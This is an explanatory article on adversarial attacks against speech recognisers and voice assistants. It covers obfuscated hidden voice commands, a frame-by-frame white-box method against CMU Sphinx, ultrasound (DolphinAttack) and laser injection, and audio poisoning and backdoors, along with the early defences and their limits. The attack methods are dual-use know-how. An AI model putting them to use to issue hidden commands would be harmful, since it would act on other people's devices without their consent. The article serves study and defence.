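# Adversarial examples against speech recognition, and how they differ from data poisoning

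## How a voice assistant turns sound into action, and where it can be attacked

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has deliberately altered or created to make a speech recogniser, a system that turns recorded speech into text, return the wrong words. A person may hear the same sound as noise, a song, or an ordinary sentence with a faint hiss behind it. Research papers usually call the recogniser ASR, for automatic speech recognition. They call the audio an adversarial example, and they call the sound an attacker adds to a recording to make one the perturbation.

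Speech recognition errors matter most when a machine acts on them. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant place orders, send messages and switch household devices based on the words the recogniser returns. An attacker can give the finished system a misleading sound, which is called an evasion attack, or tamper with the data developers use to train it, which is called a poisoning attack. Work on evading speech recognisers goes back to 2015, and poisoning attacks on them appeared in 2020.

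### From the microphone to the action

When somebody in a kitchen says "Alexa, order me a dollhouse," the sound reaches the microphone as a fast series of changes in air pressure. The device measures the pressure at regular intervals, typically 16,000 times a second, and stores each measurement as a whole number, called a sample. Telephone networks use 8,000 samples a second. Capturing a wave correctly requires at least two samples per cycle, so 16,000 samples a second covers frequencies up to 8,000 Hz.

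A small program on the device constantly checks this stream for the wake word, here "Alexa". The assistant passes sound to the full recogniser only after this program detects the wake word.

Most recognisers cut the recording into short overlapping pieces called frames instead of working on the raw samples, because speech changes constantly but is roughly steady over a few hundredths of a second. In Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). At 16,000 samples a second, each frame holds 400 samples. A two-second command makes about 200 frames.

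For each frame, a Fourier transform computes how much energy the sound carries at each frequency. Vowels differ largely in the frequencies at which their energy peaks. People distinguish low pitches much better than high ones, and recognisers do better when their input copies this. The mel scale measures pitch so that equal steps sound equally far apart. A frequency of *f* hertz lies at *m* = 1127 ln(1 + *f*/700) mels. The first 1,000 Hz take up 1,000 mels, while the 1,000 Hz between 7,000 and 8,000 take up only about 138. The software adds up the energy in 80 or 128 bands spaced along this scale and takes the logarithm of each sum, because the ear also responds to loudness roughly by ratios. The resulting 80 or 128 numbers are the frame's mel-frequency features. Many older recognisers process these further into 39 numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients or MFCCs.

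This step loses information, and attackers have exploited this. With 80 bands, 160 new samples become 80 numbers every 10 milliseconds, and the features of a frame do not record how its component waves line up in time. Many different waveforms therefore produce almost the same features, and some of them do not sound like speech to a person. The first hidden commands were such waveforms, and listeners took them for noise.

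The acoustic model, today a neural network, uses the features to estimate which speech sound or letter each frame belongs to. The decoder then produces a transcript by searching for the sequence of words that best fits those estimates and is also plausible as language. Another component classifies the transcript as a purchase, identifies "dollhouse" as the item, and calls the shopping service.

### Hybrid recognisers, end-to-end recognisers and audio-language models

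How separate these parts are depends on the design, and an attack built for one design may not fit another. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) divides the classical recogniser into feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. The search looks for the word sequence *W* that makes P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*) largest, where *X* is the features. The acoustic model supplies the first factor, how likely these sounds are if the speaker said *W*, and the language model supplies the second, how likely anyone is to say *W*.

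Classical systems connect sounds to words with a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves through unobservable states and produces an observable output at each step. In speech, the states are pieces of speech sounds, and the outputs are the features of each frame. A pronunciation dictionary lists *knife* as the sounds n, ay and f. The model links the states for these sounds in order and lets each state repeat, so it fits a speaker who stretches the vowel over thirty frames as well as one who says it in eight.

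In a hybrid recogniser, a neural network estimates the state for every frame and a hidden Markov model models the sequence of states. Jurafsky and Martin date the idea to around 1990 and its success to about 2012, when hybrids overtook systems that used simpler statistics in place of the network. Training a hybrid takes several rounds. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) describes how an older model first assigns a state to every frame of the training recordings, and the network then learns to predict those assignments. VenoMave, a poisoning attack from 2020, exploits this frame-by-frame learning.

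An end-to-end recogniser replaces the separate parts with a single network, the change that *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) calls a new breakthrough. Developers train it on recordings paired with transcripts, and by 2023 Prabhavalkar and colleagues could describe it as the prominent approach. The network has to cope with recordings that contain far more frames than letters. One solution, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), makes the network output a letter or a blank at every frame. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks gives the text: with "–" for the blank, the ten frames "s – – e e – e e – –" come out as *see*. Many such paths *A* lead to the same text *C*, and the probability of the text is the sum over all of them:

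P(*C* | *X*) = Σ_A Π_t P(*a*_t | *X*)

Here *a*_t is the symbol that path *A* has at frame *t*. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to raise this number for that sentence. If the attacker knows the network's parameters, they can compute how a small change to each sample would affect the number.

Whisper uses an encoder and a decoder instead. The encoder turns a 30-second window of 3,000 frames into 1,500 vectors. The decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on the sound and on the text so far. One wrong word early in a sentence can therefore cause errors in later words. OpenAI has published Whisper's parameters, though not its training data, so anyone can examine how it responds to a given sound.

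An end-to-end recogniser still outputs text, whereas an audio-language model takes sound directly into a large language model and replies without an intermediate transcript. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) contrasts this with a cascade, in which a recogniser writes a transcript, a language model answers it and a synthesiser speaks the answer. Cascades are slow, and their parts can work poorly together. *AuRA* (2026) adds that the transcript is a bottleneck between speech and language. But the transcript is useful for security, because a program can log and check it before anything acts on it.

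It is less clear how much changes inside the model when the transcript is removed. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared audio-language models with cascades built around the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost the same as its matched cascade, as if it were transcribing internally, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The cascades did better in background noise. The comparison did not involve attacks, but it suggests that methods for making a recogniser return the wrong words could also work on some audio-language models but not others. This matters more now that the newest attacks target voice agents, which are assistants that act on speech by calling tools such as search, email or payment.

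### Counting errors and measuring loudness

Researchers score a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, inserted and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone sentence in which the recogniser substituted six words, inserted three and missed one, for a rate of 10/13, or 76.9%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. Strong systems of 2023–24 had a word error rate of 1.4% on clean audiobook recordings and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation recorded with distant microphones, so a recogniser in a living room may make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking it.

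Word error rate is a poor measure of a targeted attack, which must produce a specific output chosen by the attacker. If the target is "unlock the front door" and the system gets one of the four words wrong, the word error rate against that target is only 25%, but the door may well stay locked. The share of attempts that produce the whole intended sentence is a more informative measure.

Researchers usually give the loudness of a perturbation in decibels (dB) relative to the recording that carries it. The figure is 20 × log₁₀(*a*/*b*), where *a* is the perturbation's amplitude and *b* is the recording's. A perturbation with half the recording's amplitude is at about −6 dB, one with a tenth is at −20 dB, and one with a hundredth is at −40 dB. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a perturbation at −20 dB has a hundredth of the recording's power.

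Some papers invert the ratio and report the same level as a signal-to-noise ratio of +20 dB. Some compare peaks and others compare averages over the whole recording, so figures from two papers may not be comparable. A decibel figure also doesn't show whether a person will notice the noise. A hiss at −40 dB may be inaudible under a loud vowel but audible in the pause after it. The relevant limit is the masking threshold, the loudness below which a listener cannot hear one sound because of another near it in pitch or time.

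### Evasion and poisoning

The two kinds of attack happen at different stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the training stage from the deployment stage. Poisoning attacks take place during training, when an attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. After deployment, an attacker can alter the inputs to the finished model to change its outputs, which is called evasion.

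An evasion attack does not change the model, so the recogniser works normally once the sound stops. Poisoning does change the model, and the change persists until somebody repairs or retrains it.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input in use. During training, the attacker gives the model a hidden rule to produce the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger is present. The trigger can be a particular sound, such as a chime, or a property of the audio. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests may not detect the backdoor. Targeted poisoning, by contrast, changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.

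An attacker has some opportunities to poison speech data. Common Voice, a public collection, held 33,150 hours in 133 languages when Jurafsky and Martin described it. Volunteers record its sentences, and other contributors verify the recordings. One person would need about 78 years of continuous listening to check the 680,000 hours of speech used to train the second version of Whisper, so automatic filters have to do most of the checking.

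For generative systems, which include the language models behind voice agents, NIST's taxonomy replaces evasion with direct prompting, in which the attacker is the system's own user, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in outside material that the system takes in. A command hidden in a video that a voice agent processes would be indirect prompt injection. Like evasion, both attacks come after the model is finished and arrive in its input.

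Attackers also differ in what they know and in how their sound reaches the model. The following terms cover most of the cases.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| White-box attack | The attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters |
| Black-box attack | The attacker has no more than the model's answers |
| Surrogate model | A model that the attacker trains or copies to stand in for the victim's |
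| Transfer | The success of an attack built on one model against another |
| Universal perturbation | One added sound that works on many different recordings |
| Over the air | Through a loudspeaker and a microphone, not as a file |
| Adaptive attack | An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat |

White-box attacks make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues defend studying them as a test of the worst case. Companies keep the parameters of their commercial assistants secret, so an attacker must use black-box methods or develop the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it. Playing the sound over the air is also difficult, because the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone all alter a waveform that the attacker may have tuned sample by sample.

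### A channel open to anyone within earshot

A microphone picks up sound from anyone nearby and from any loudspeaker in the room. Two incidents in 2017 involved only clearly audible speech on television.

On 5 January the San Diego station CW6 covered a six-year-old in Texas who had asked her parents' Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, to play dollhouse with her and get her one. According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), a $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies arrived. The presenter, Jim Patton, said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" He was describing a past order, but the system treated his words as a request, and viewers complained that their Echoes had tried to order dollhouses too. Quartz noted that voice purchasing was on by default. It is uncertain whether any order went through, because The Register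 and CNN's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017) describe attempts, whereas Fortune (2017) wrote of erroneous purchases.

Three months later, Burger King deliberately set off other people's devices. Its 15-second advertisement ended with an actor saying to the camera, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" (Kell, 2017, *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). Google Home speakers near the television responded by reading out the start of the Wikipedia article. According to the advertising agency's award entry on Love the Work (2017), the plan was to stretch the commercial to 30 seconds by finishing it on the viewer's device. The agency's own figure for the number of devices is in the thousands. The stunt also relied on text that strangers could edit, and pranksters changed the article to list toenails and cyanide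 among the ingredients (IBTimes UK, *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*).

Google appears to have blocked the advertisement the same afternoon. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that a live person could still ask the question and get an answer, which suggests that Google matched the recording rather than the words. Such a block works against one recording broadcast to everybody, but the company would have nothing to match in advance if an attacker made a sound for a single victim.

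A more serious attacker could do whatever the owner has authorized the assistant to do, such as buy things, send messages in the owner's name, or perhaps open a lock. Attackers could do more with voice agents that have access to email or payments. Several ordinary safeguards make these attacks harder, though some are much stronger than others.

The wake word prevents accidental activation better than it prevents attacks, because everybody knows it. Both television incidents included it. Voice match, which compares the speaker with a stored profile of the owner, is a stronger check. In April 2017, Android phones offered voice match, but Google's and Amazon's smart speakers did not. Both companies have since added it.

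Confirmation is especially useful for protecting purchases. Mommyish's *Little Girl Accidentally Sets Off Chain of Unwanted Dollhouse Orders* explained that Amazon's customers could turn off voice purchasing or require a code. The Texan parents set a code afterwards, according to the AI Incident Database. A spoken "yes" would protect less, because an attacker can play that too.

Distance also makes an attack harder. In open air the amplitude of a sound halves with each doubling of distance, so sound from a loudspeaker eight metres away arrives about 18 dB weaker than from the same loudspeaker at one metre. A broadcast avoids this problem because it plays through a loudspeaker already in the victim's living room. Finally, the assistant usually answers aloud, which reveals the attack to anyone at home.

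Both incidents used speech that people could hear and understand. As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using hidden audio against a real victim outside research. This statement rests mainly on news coverage, which is weak evidence because a household that finds an odd order in its history has little reason to suspect a sound nobody noticed, and the recording may no longer exist. Vassilev and colleagues list prominent real-world examples of evasion, none involving audio, but the list dates from March 2025 and they don't claim it is complete.

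Some real attackers use simple methods. People trying to get past ID.me's face-recognition checks wore masks or held up pictures of somebody else, and one man used wigs. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. Hidden audio may be absent from recorded attacks partly because easier methods still work. If so, stronger safeguards against plain spoken commands could make hidden audio more attractive.

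## Commands that sound like noise

By 2015, owners of Android phones had noticed that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often responded to "cocaine noodles" as if it were "OK Google". In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked whether an attacker could exploit such mishearings with a sound that a phone would accept as a command but a person would dismiss as noise.

The main scenario is set in an elevator. The loudspeaker plays a command that passengers take for electronic noise, and a phone in somebody's pocket responds by texting a premium-rate number that the attacker owns or by opening a web page that installs malware. Recognisers usually discard sounds that are too quiet or outside the frequency range of speech, so this attack relies on passengers hearing the command without understanding it.

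Attackers can exploit a speech recognizer's mishearings. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) describes a made-up phrase, pronounced roughly "ay dooble", that woke the assistant. The assistant's running transcript changed from "hey dude" to "hey Google" while the sound was still coming in.

### Rebuilding a command from its features

Vaidya and colleagues started with a recording of the command and removed detail that the recogniser did not need. Their program computes the recording's MFCCs, the features that most recognisers used at the time, and then reverses the calculation to produce a new recording with noise in place of the detail that the MFCCs leave out. The recogniser still gets nearly the same features, but a listener loses many of the cues that make speech easy to follow.

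Four settings control the damage: the length of each frame, the step from one frame to the next, the number of frequency bands, and the number of coefficients the program keeps. The attacker doesn't know which settings the victim's recogniser uses, so has to use trial and error. If the recogniser returns the wrong words for a candidate sound, the attacker makes the next one more faithful to the original. If it returns the right words, a person listens to the candidate, and the attacker makes the next one rougher if that person can understand the command. The attacker does this testing beforehand, so the victim hears only the finished sound.

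For the 2015 test, two researchers listened to about 500 candidates each and kept 105. They then narrowed the choice with the help of paid online listeners, preferring commands that people found hard to understand. With the loudspeakers 30 cm from a Samsung Galaxy S4 in a fairly quiet room, every selected command worked, including ones that placed a call, sent a text message and opened a website. More than 95% of listeners had transcribed the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly. Their transcriptions of the altered version included "cookie coo coo", "I can't go back" and "Seek approval", although one listener came close with "Open Google". Well-known names are harder to hide, as listeners guessed "facebook.com" more often than the less famous "xkcd.com".

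### Two phones at three metres

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) repeated the attack under harder conditions. The team included all four researchers from the earlier paper. They put a Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both using Google's recogniser, about three metres from the loudspeakers in a conference room. Ceiling loudspeakers played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. The commands reached the phones at 88 dB against background noise of 73 dB, a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. Paid online listeners transcribed the same commands, with a bonus for correct answers, and four of the paper's authors judged whether each transcription had the right meaning.

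| Command | Version | Accepted by the phones | Understood by listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | Ordinary | 36 of 40 | 89% |
| "OK Google" | Obfuscated | 38 of 40 | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | Ordinary | 30 of 40 | 69% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | Obfuscated | 18 of 40 | 24% |
| "Call 911" | Ordinary | 36 of 40 | 87% |
| "Call 911" | Obfuscated | 16 of 40 | 94% |

The attack worked best on the wake phrase, which the phones accepted at least as often as the ordinary version. "Call 911" failed completely as a hidden command, because listeners understood it better than the phones did. Carlini and colleagues had thought their version was unintelligible. They already knew the words, and people tend to hear the words in a distorted recording when they know what it says. The researchers suggest that several rounds of testing on outsiders would have caught the mistake. The phrase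 may also be so familiar to Americans that they recognise it from very little sound.

In a real attack, the phone must recognise the wake phrase and then a command. If the two succeed independently, the figures for "OK Google" and airplane mode imply that the whole sequence would work about 43% of the time in this much noise. In quieter conditions, the phones often transcribed obfuscated commands correctly at least 80% of the time. They failed to identify speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 5 dB, so the test distance was already close to the maximum. An attacker could avoid the distance limit by using a loudspeaker already near the phone, for example by putting the command in a streamed video.

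### Building the sound frame by frame

Carlini and colleagues also built a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, a classical open-source recogniser that uses a hidden Markov model. Sphinx splits each speech sound into three states, for its beginning, middle and end, and describes each state with eight Gaussian distributions, which are roughly eight typical patterns of features.

The group first tried to match the features of a spoken command exactly, using full knowledge of how Sphinx computes them, but the results were no better than the black-box attack's. The results improved when the group targeted the sequence of states instead. Many different features can lead Sphinx to the same state, so the commands could differ more from anything a person would say.

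The attack also shortens every speech sound, trying to use only four frames for a sound that may last a dozen in normal speech. A hidden Markov model is fairly insensitive to how long a sound lasts because its states can repeat, but human listeners depend on duration. If Sphinx fails to recognise the result, the attacker allows more frames.

The program then works through the command one frame at a time. A Sphinx frame has 410 samples, and 250 of them overlap with the previous frame, which leaves 160 to choose. For each frame the program does the following:

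1. It takes the eight patterns for the next state as possible targets. Each has 39 numbers: 13 coefficients and 26 that describe how those coefficients change over time.
2. For each pattern it calculates which 13 coefficients would fit best, given the frames it has already fixed, and it keeps the best of the eight results as the target *t*.
3. It searches for the 160 new samples *x* that minimise ‖MFCC(*s*, *x*) − *t*‖², where *s* is the 250 samples carried over. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that reduces the error.

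The search sometimes misses the target, so the program bases its next calculation on the coefficients it actually reached. It solves for the command in steps rather than all at once because Sphinx keeps only the 100 most likely interpretations as it goes, and could discard the right one early if the command began with a poor match.

These sounds worked when given to the recogniser as files but failed when played through a loudspeaker. Gradient descent tends to produce sharp spikes that a loudspeaker's membrane cannot move fast enough to reproduce. Penalising the spikes and modelling the loudspeaker's distortion helped, but not enough. The group then included the loudspeaker and microphone in the optimisation. The program played each attempt, recorded it, and corrected its target by the difference. One command, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours to make and lasted 101 frames, or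 about a second. Over a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, in a quiet room, Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 plays. An attacker can reuse the file, but only on the loudspeaker used to make it.

Listeners got the meaning of a hidden command right in only one of 377 transcriptions, compared with 74% for ordinary speech. Three-quarters of the hidden-command transcriptions shared no word with the command. In another test, listeners heard a hidden command between two phrases spoken by a person, and only 24% tried to transcribe it.

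### What people can still make out

Transcribing an unfamiliar sound is hard, so people may understand more than they can write down. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) made new commands with the white-box method and gave listeners easier tasks with two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Listeners picked the command over the same clip played backwards 70.6% of the time. They chose the right last word for a familiar phrase, such as "milk" after "It is no use crying over spilled", 67.6% of the time, and the right answer to a spoken sum 64.6% of the time. If listeners guessed whenever they didn't understand a sum, a score of 64.6% would mean they understood about 29% of the sums.

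This weakens the claim that the commands are unintelligible, but it doesn't mean the elevator passengers would notice one. Lepori and Firestone told their listeners that the clips contained hidden English, and let them replay the clips. An owner who already suspects an attack is in a similar position. Somebody thinking about something else is probably more like the listeners who ignored the sound between two spoken phrases. Lepori and Firestone also left out the correction for loudspeakers to make comprehension harder, so the scores may not carry over exactly to commands played in a room.

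People and machines use somewhat different information to recognise speech. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* tested this on two networks trained to recognise spoken words. The researchers created sounds that had the same effect as a real word on a chosen stage of the network. When they matched a late stage, the sounds resembled noise and people were much worse at recognising the word. Such sounds could be a useful starting point for an attack.

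Other kinds of distortion affect people and machines in much the same way. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) reports that neural recognisers tolerate shuffled, locally reversed, stretched and compressed speech over roughly the same ranges as people. Any of these distortions may therefore make a command unintelligible to the machine at about the same point as to a listener. The attacker needs a distortion that impairs human recognition much more than the machine's.

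### The first defences

Carlini and colleagues knew of no device that defended against hidden commands, so they examined several possible defenses. The simplest was to have the device beep, vibrate or flash whenever it accepts a command. This helps only if the owner is present and can still undo the action, and people soon learn to ignore routine alerts. Cancelling a beep with an opposite sound is nearly impossible, because the attacker would have to cancel it at both of the owner's ears and at the device's microphone, and in their model only one loudspeaker position could do that. But the attacker may not need to cancel the beep, since Vaidya and colleagues had already suggested following the command with enough noise to drown out the phone's reply.

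The group wanted a spoken confirmation step that an attacker could not pass simply by playing audio, so they considered audio CAPTCHAs, in which the user repeats distorted speech meant to be hard for computers to recognise. They ran 50 challenges from each of two existing systems through Google's recogniser. It perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of those from Google's own reCaptcha and more than half of those from NLP Captcha. The challenges are also hard for people, and answering one before every command would make speaking to a device much less convenient.

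Another defence was to degrade the sound slightly before recognition, on the theory that hidden commands are already close to the limit of what a machine can recognise. Keeping a random 80% of the samples cut the share of hidden commands that Google transcribed correctly from 41.74% to 7.49%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by 14.35%. Keeping 92% lowered that accuracy by only 1.06%, but Google still transcribed 26.60% of hidden commands correctly, nearly two-thirds of the rate without the defence.

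The most promising defense was a classifier, a program that uses general properties of the sound to judge whether a command is ordinary speech or an obfuscated one. It detected 99.8% of obfuscated commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of ordinary ones. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would lose one about every 25 days. However, the group trained and tested it on commands made with the same black-box method. When they gave it 51 commands from the white-box attack, it caught only 69.3%. They also did not try to design a command that would get past it, so the 99.8% is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who did. Later detectors have faced the same problem.

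### Signal processing against many recognisers

The white-box attack needed a known model, a particular loudspeaker and more than a day of computing. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, dropped all three requirements. They altered recordings with simple signal processing that most recognisers should ignore, whatever model comes afterwards. They had four methods:

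- **Time-domain inversion** reverses the sound within very short windows. This largely preserves the strength of each frequency but makes the waveform jagged.
- **Random phase generation** uses the fact that a Fourier transform describes each frequency by two numbers, *a* and *b*, while recognisers usually keep only the magnitude √(*a*² + *b*²). The attacker can replace *a* and *b* with any other pair that has the same magnitude.
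- **High-frequency addition** adds loud tones above about 8,000 Hz, which recognisers filter out and people find distracting or painful.
- **Time scaling** speeds up the command as far as the recogniser will tolerate.

The group tested ten speech recognisers and two speaker identification systems. They produced about 20,000 altered recordings that the systems accepted as files. The paper's 100% success rate means they found at least one working recording for every phrase they tried on each system, not that every attempt worked. Making a candidate recording took less than a second, and finding one that worked on a commercial system took fewer than ten queries. The speaker identification services also attributed every altered recording to the original speaker, so an attacker with a suitable recording of the owner might also get past a voice check.

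They also tested seven of the recognisers over the air, with a microphone one foot from a loudspeaker. Google's and Bing's each transcribed all four phrases correctly, IBM's and Houndify's three, and Wit.ai's two. Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of the recordings they played to it. Kaldi-DNN, an open-source system, failed on every recording they first chose, but got all four phrases right when they switched to less distorted ones. They left out wake phrases because each assistant is especially sensitive to its own, which would have inflated the results.

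The study's main weakness is that Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test. They argued that online surveys leave too much uncontrolled, and relied on established findings about hearing, such as that people perceive abrupt, irregular sound as noise. Research on reversed speech gives some reason to doubt that listeners would hear the commands as noise. Ueda, Nakajima and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*, tested 117 native speakers of four languages and found that they understood sentences almost perfectly when the reversed segments were shorter than 45 milliseconds. That finding may not apply to the attack, because its over-the-air windows lasted only 1 to 3.4 milliseconds, much shorter than the segments in the listening experiments, and so cut the waveform far more often.

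In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) re-created the black-box commands of 2016 and several of the 2019 alterations, and estimated their intelligibility with a formula that gives clearer speech a higher score. The 2016 commands, which were rebuilt from features, scored 0.57, those with time inversion 0.42, and those with random phase 0.06. Time inversion seemed to hide speech somewhat better than the older method. Random phase hid it best, but no recogniser accepted any of the random-phase recordings.

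The commands rebuilt from features still worked in 28 of 30 trials when sent as audio files to the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and those made with time inversion worked in 27. When played through a loudspeaker 50 cm from five commercial assistants, the rebuilt commands worked in only 4 of 50 trials and the time-inverted ones in 7. None worked on Siri or Samsung's Bixby. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sound lost quality travelling through the air and that assistants ignore noisy input to avoid waking by accident. They also played the commands at about 75 dB, well below the 88 dB used in 2016, which may explain some of the decline. The wake phrase was the easiest part to hide in 2016, but none of the hidden wake phrases worked in the re-test, even as files.

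## Commands carried by ultrasound and light

The obfuscated commands of 2015 and 2016 still made a noise that an owner could notice. In 2017, researchers sent commands as ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and in 2019 another group sent them as light. In both cases the recogniser receives a fairly ordinary recording of a spoken command, because the attack takes place in the microphone.

### Why a microphone recovers speech from ultrasound

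Human hearing stops at about 20,000 Hz, or 20 kHz. The microphone in a phone or smart speaker has a thin membrane that moves with the air pressure, followed by an amplifier and a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies too high for people to hear. Ideally the voltage would be exactly proportional to the pressure, but real membranes and amplifiers distort it a little. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the voltage produced by an incoming sound *s* as

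*A s*(t) + *B s*²(t)

where the squared term is normally an unwanted and very weak distortion. To exploit it, the attacker takes a recording *m* of the command, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone. AM radio carries speech on a radio wave in the same way. The transmitted sound is

*s*(t) = (1 + *m*(t)) cos(ωt)

All its frequencies lie close to that of the tone, so a person hears nothing. The squared term, however, brings the command back down. Since cos²(ωt) equals ½ + ½ cos(2ωt), it comes to

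*B s*²(t) = (*B*/2)(1 + 2*m*(t) + *m*²(t))(1 + cos(2ωt))

The filter removes everything near the tone's frequency and near twice that frequency, which leaves

*B*/2 + *B m*(t) + (*B*/2) *m*²(t)

The constant term is silent, the middle term is the command, and the last term is a distortion at most half as strong as the command. The filter cannot remove the command because the squaring has already moved it to the frequencies of ordinary speech. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, give a simpler example in which inaudible tones of 38 and 40 kHz leave a 2 kHz tone in the recording.

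### What DolphinAttack reached

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 16 device models with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. They placed each device in a fairly quiet room with its most responsive microphone facing the ultrasonic loudspeaker, and counted a command only if the device got every word right. The greatest distance at which commands worked varied widely between devices.

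| Device | Wake phrase | Command |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 87 cm | 88 cm |
| iPhone SE | 25 cm | 30 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| Audi Q3 | Not applicable | 10 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | Failed |

The commands started a FaceTime call, put a phone into airplane mode and operated the Audi's navigation system. Siri was supposed to respond only to its owner's voice, but after the researchers trained an iPhone 4s on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices also woke it.

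Background noise was a bigger obstacle. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. A portable version built around a smartphone worked from only 2 cm away, or 27 cm with an added amplifier, and at some frequencies it leaked a sound like crickets.

Song and Mittal (2017) reported a similar attack in the same month, in a paper also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, with a range of two to three metres. According to Roy and colleagues, it reached the longer distance only by becoming partly audible. Loudspeakers distort sound as microphones do, so one playing the ultrasound at high power also squares the signal, and people nearby begin to hear the command.

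Roy and colleagues avoided this by dividing the command's frequencies among 61 small ultrasonic loudspeakers, so that the leakage from each one fell mostly below 50 Hz, where hearing is poor. They chose the division to keep the combined leakage below the threshold of hearing at every frequency. This extended the range to 25 feet (7.6 m) against an Echo, an iPhone and Samsung devices. The attack worked from outside a house through open windows, but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

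### Light in place of sound

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser beam to match a recorded command and aimed it at the microphone's opening. The microphone produced the same signal as it would for sound. Blue and red light worked about equally well, and glass does not block the beam.

The researchers opened a microphone to find out why. The strongest response came from the chip that turns the membrane's movement into a voltage, because light striking a semiconductor creates a current. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, it stopped responding, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They think the light makes the membrane vibrate slightly. In a real device, the beam probably affects both the chip and the membrane.

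The researchers tested 17 devices and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row. With a laser no stronger than a legal US laser pointer, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus responded from the far end of a 110-metre corridor. With a laser twelve times as strong, most smart speakers responded across a 50-metre corridor. Phones and tablets were much harder to attack, even with the stronger laser. An iPad responded from 20 metres, an iPhone XR from 10, and a Galaxy S9 and a Pixel 2 only within five.

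In a more realistic test, the group aimed the weaker laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor window sill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-pane window.

Smart speakers at the time did not check whose voice was asking to unlock a door. Some locks asked for a spoken PIN, but one popular model allowed unlimited guesses, so a program could try every four-digit code in about 36 hours. Phones checked for the owner's voice, but only on the wake phrase. For each of the four phones and tablets, the researchers found that at least one of an online speech synthesiser's 18 English voices passed this check.

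The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, which is practical for a speaker on a window sill but difficult for a phone someone is carrying. Thick fabric over the microphone may block the beam. The owner could also see the spot of light, notice the device's indicator lights or hear its reply. Sugawara and colleagues found partial solutions to some of these problems. An invisible infrared beam worked at 30 cm, though for safety they did not test it at longer range, and an attacker can first tell the device to turn down its volume.

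### A correct transcript of the wrong sound

An adversarial example makes a model return a wrong answer. Commands carried by ultrasound or light arguably don't meet that definition, because the recogniser correctly transcribes what the microphone delivers. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognisers, describes how the device records the inaudible command and then executes it as though a person had spoken.

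The DolphinAttack results support this. Zhang and colleagues compared a synthetic "Hey" with the version that a phone recovered from ultrasound. The recovered version's features differed from the original's by more than those of an ordinary playback did, but by less than the usual limit for recognisable speech. Commands in five languages worked almost equally well on an Apple Watch. All the iPhones ran Siri, but the range for a command varied from 4 cm on an iPhone 6s to 175 cm on an iPhone 4s, which suggests that the difference came from the microphones and circuits.

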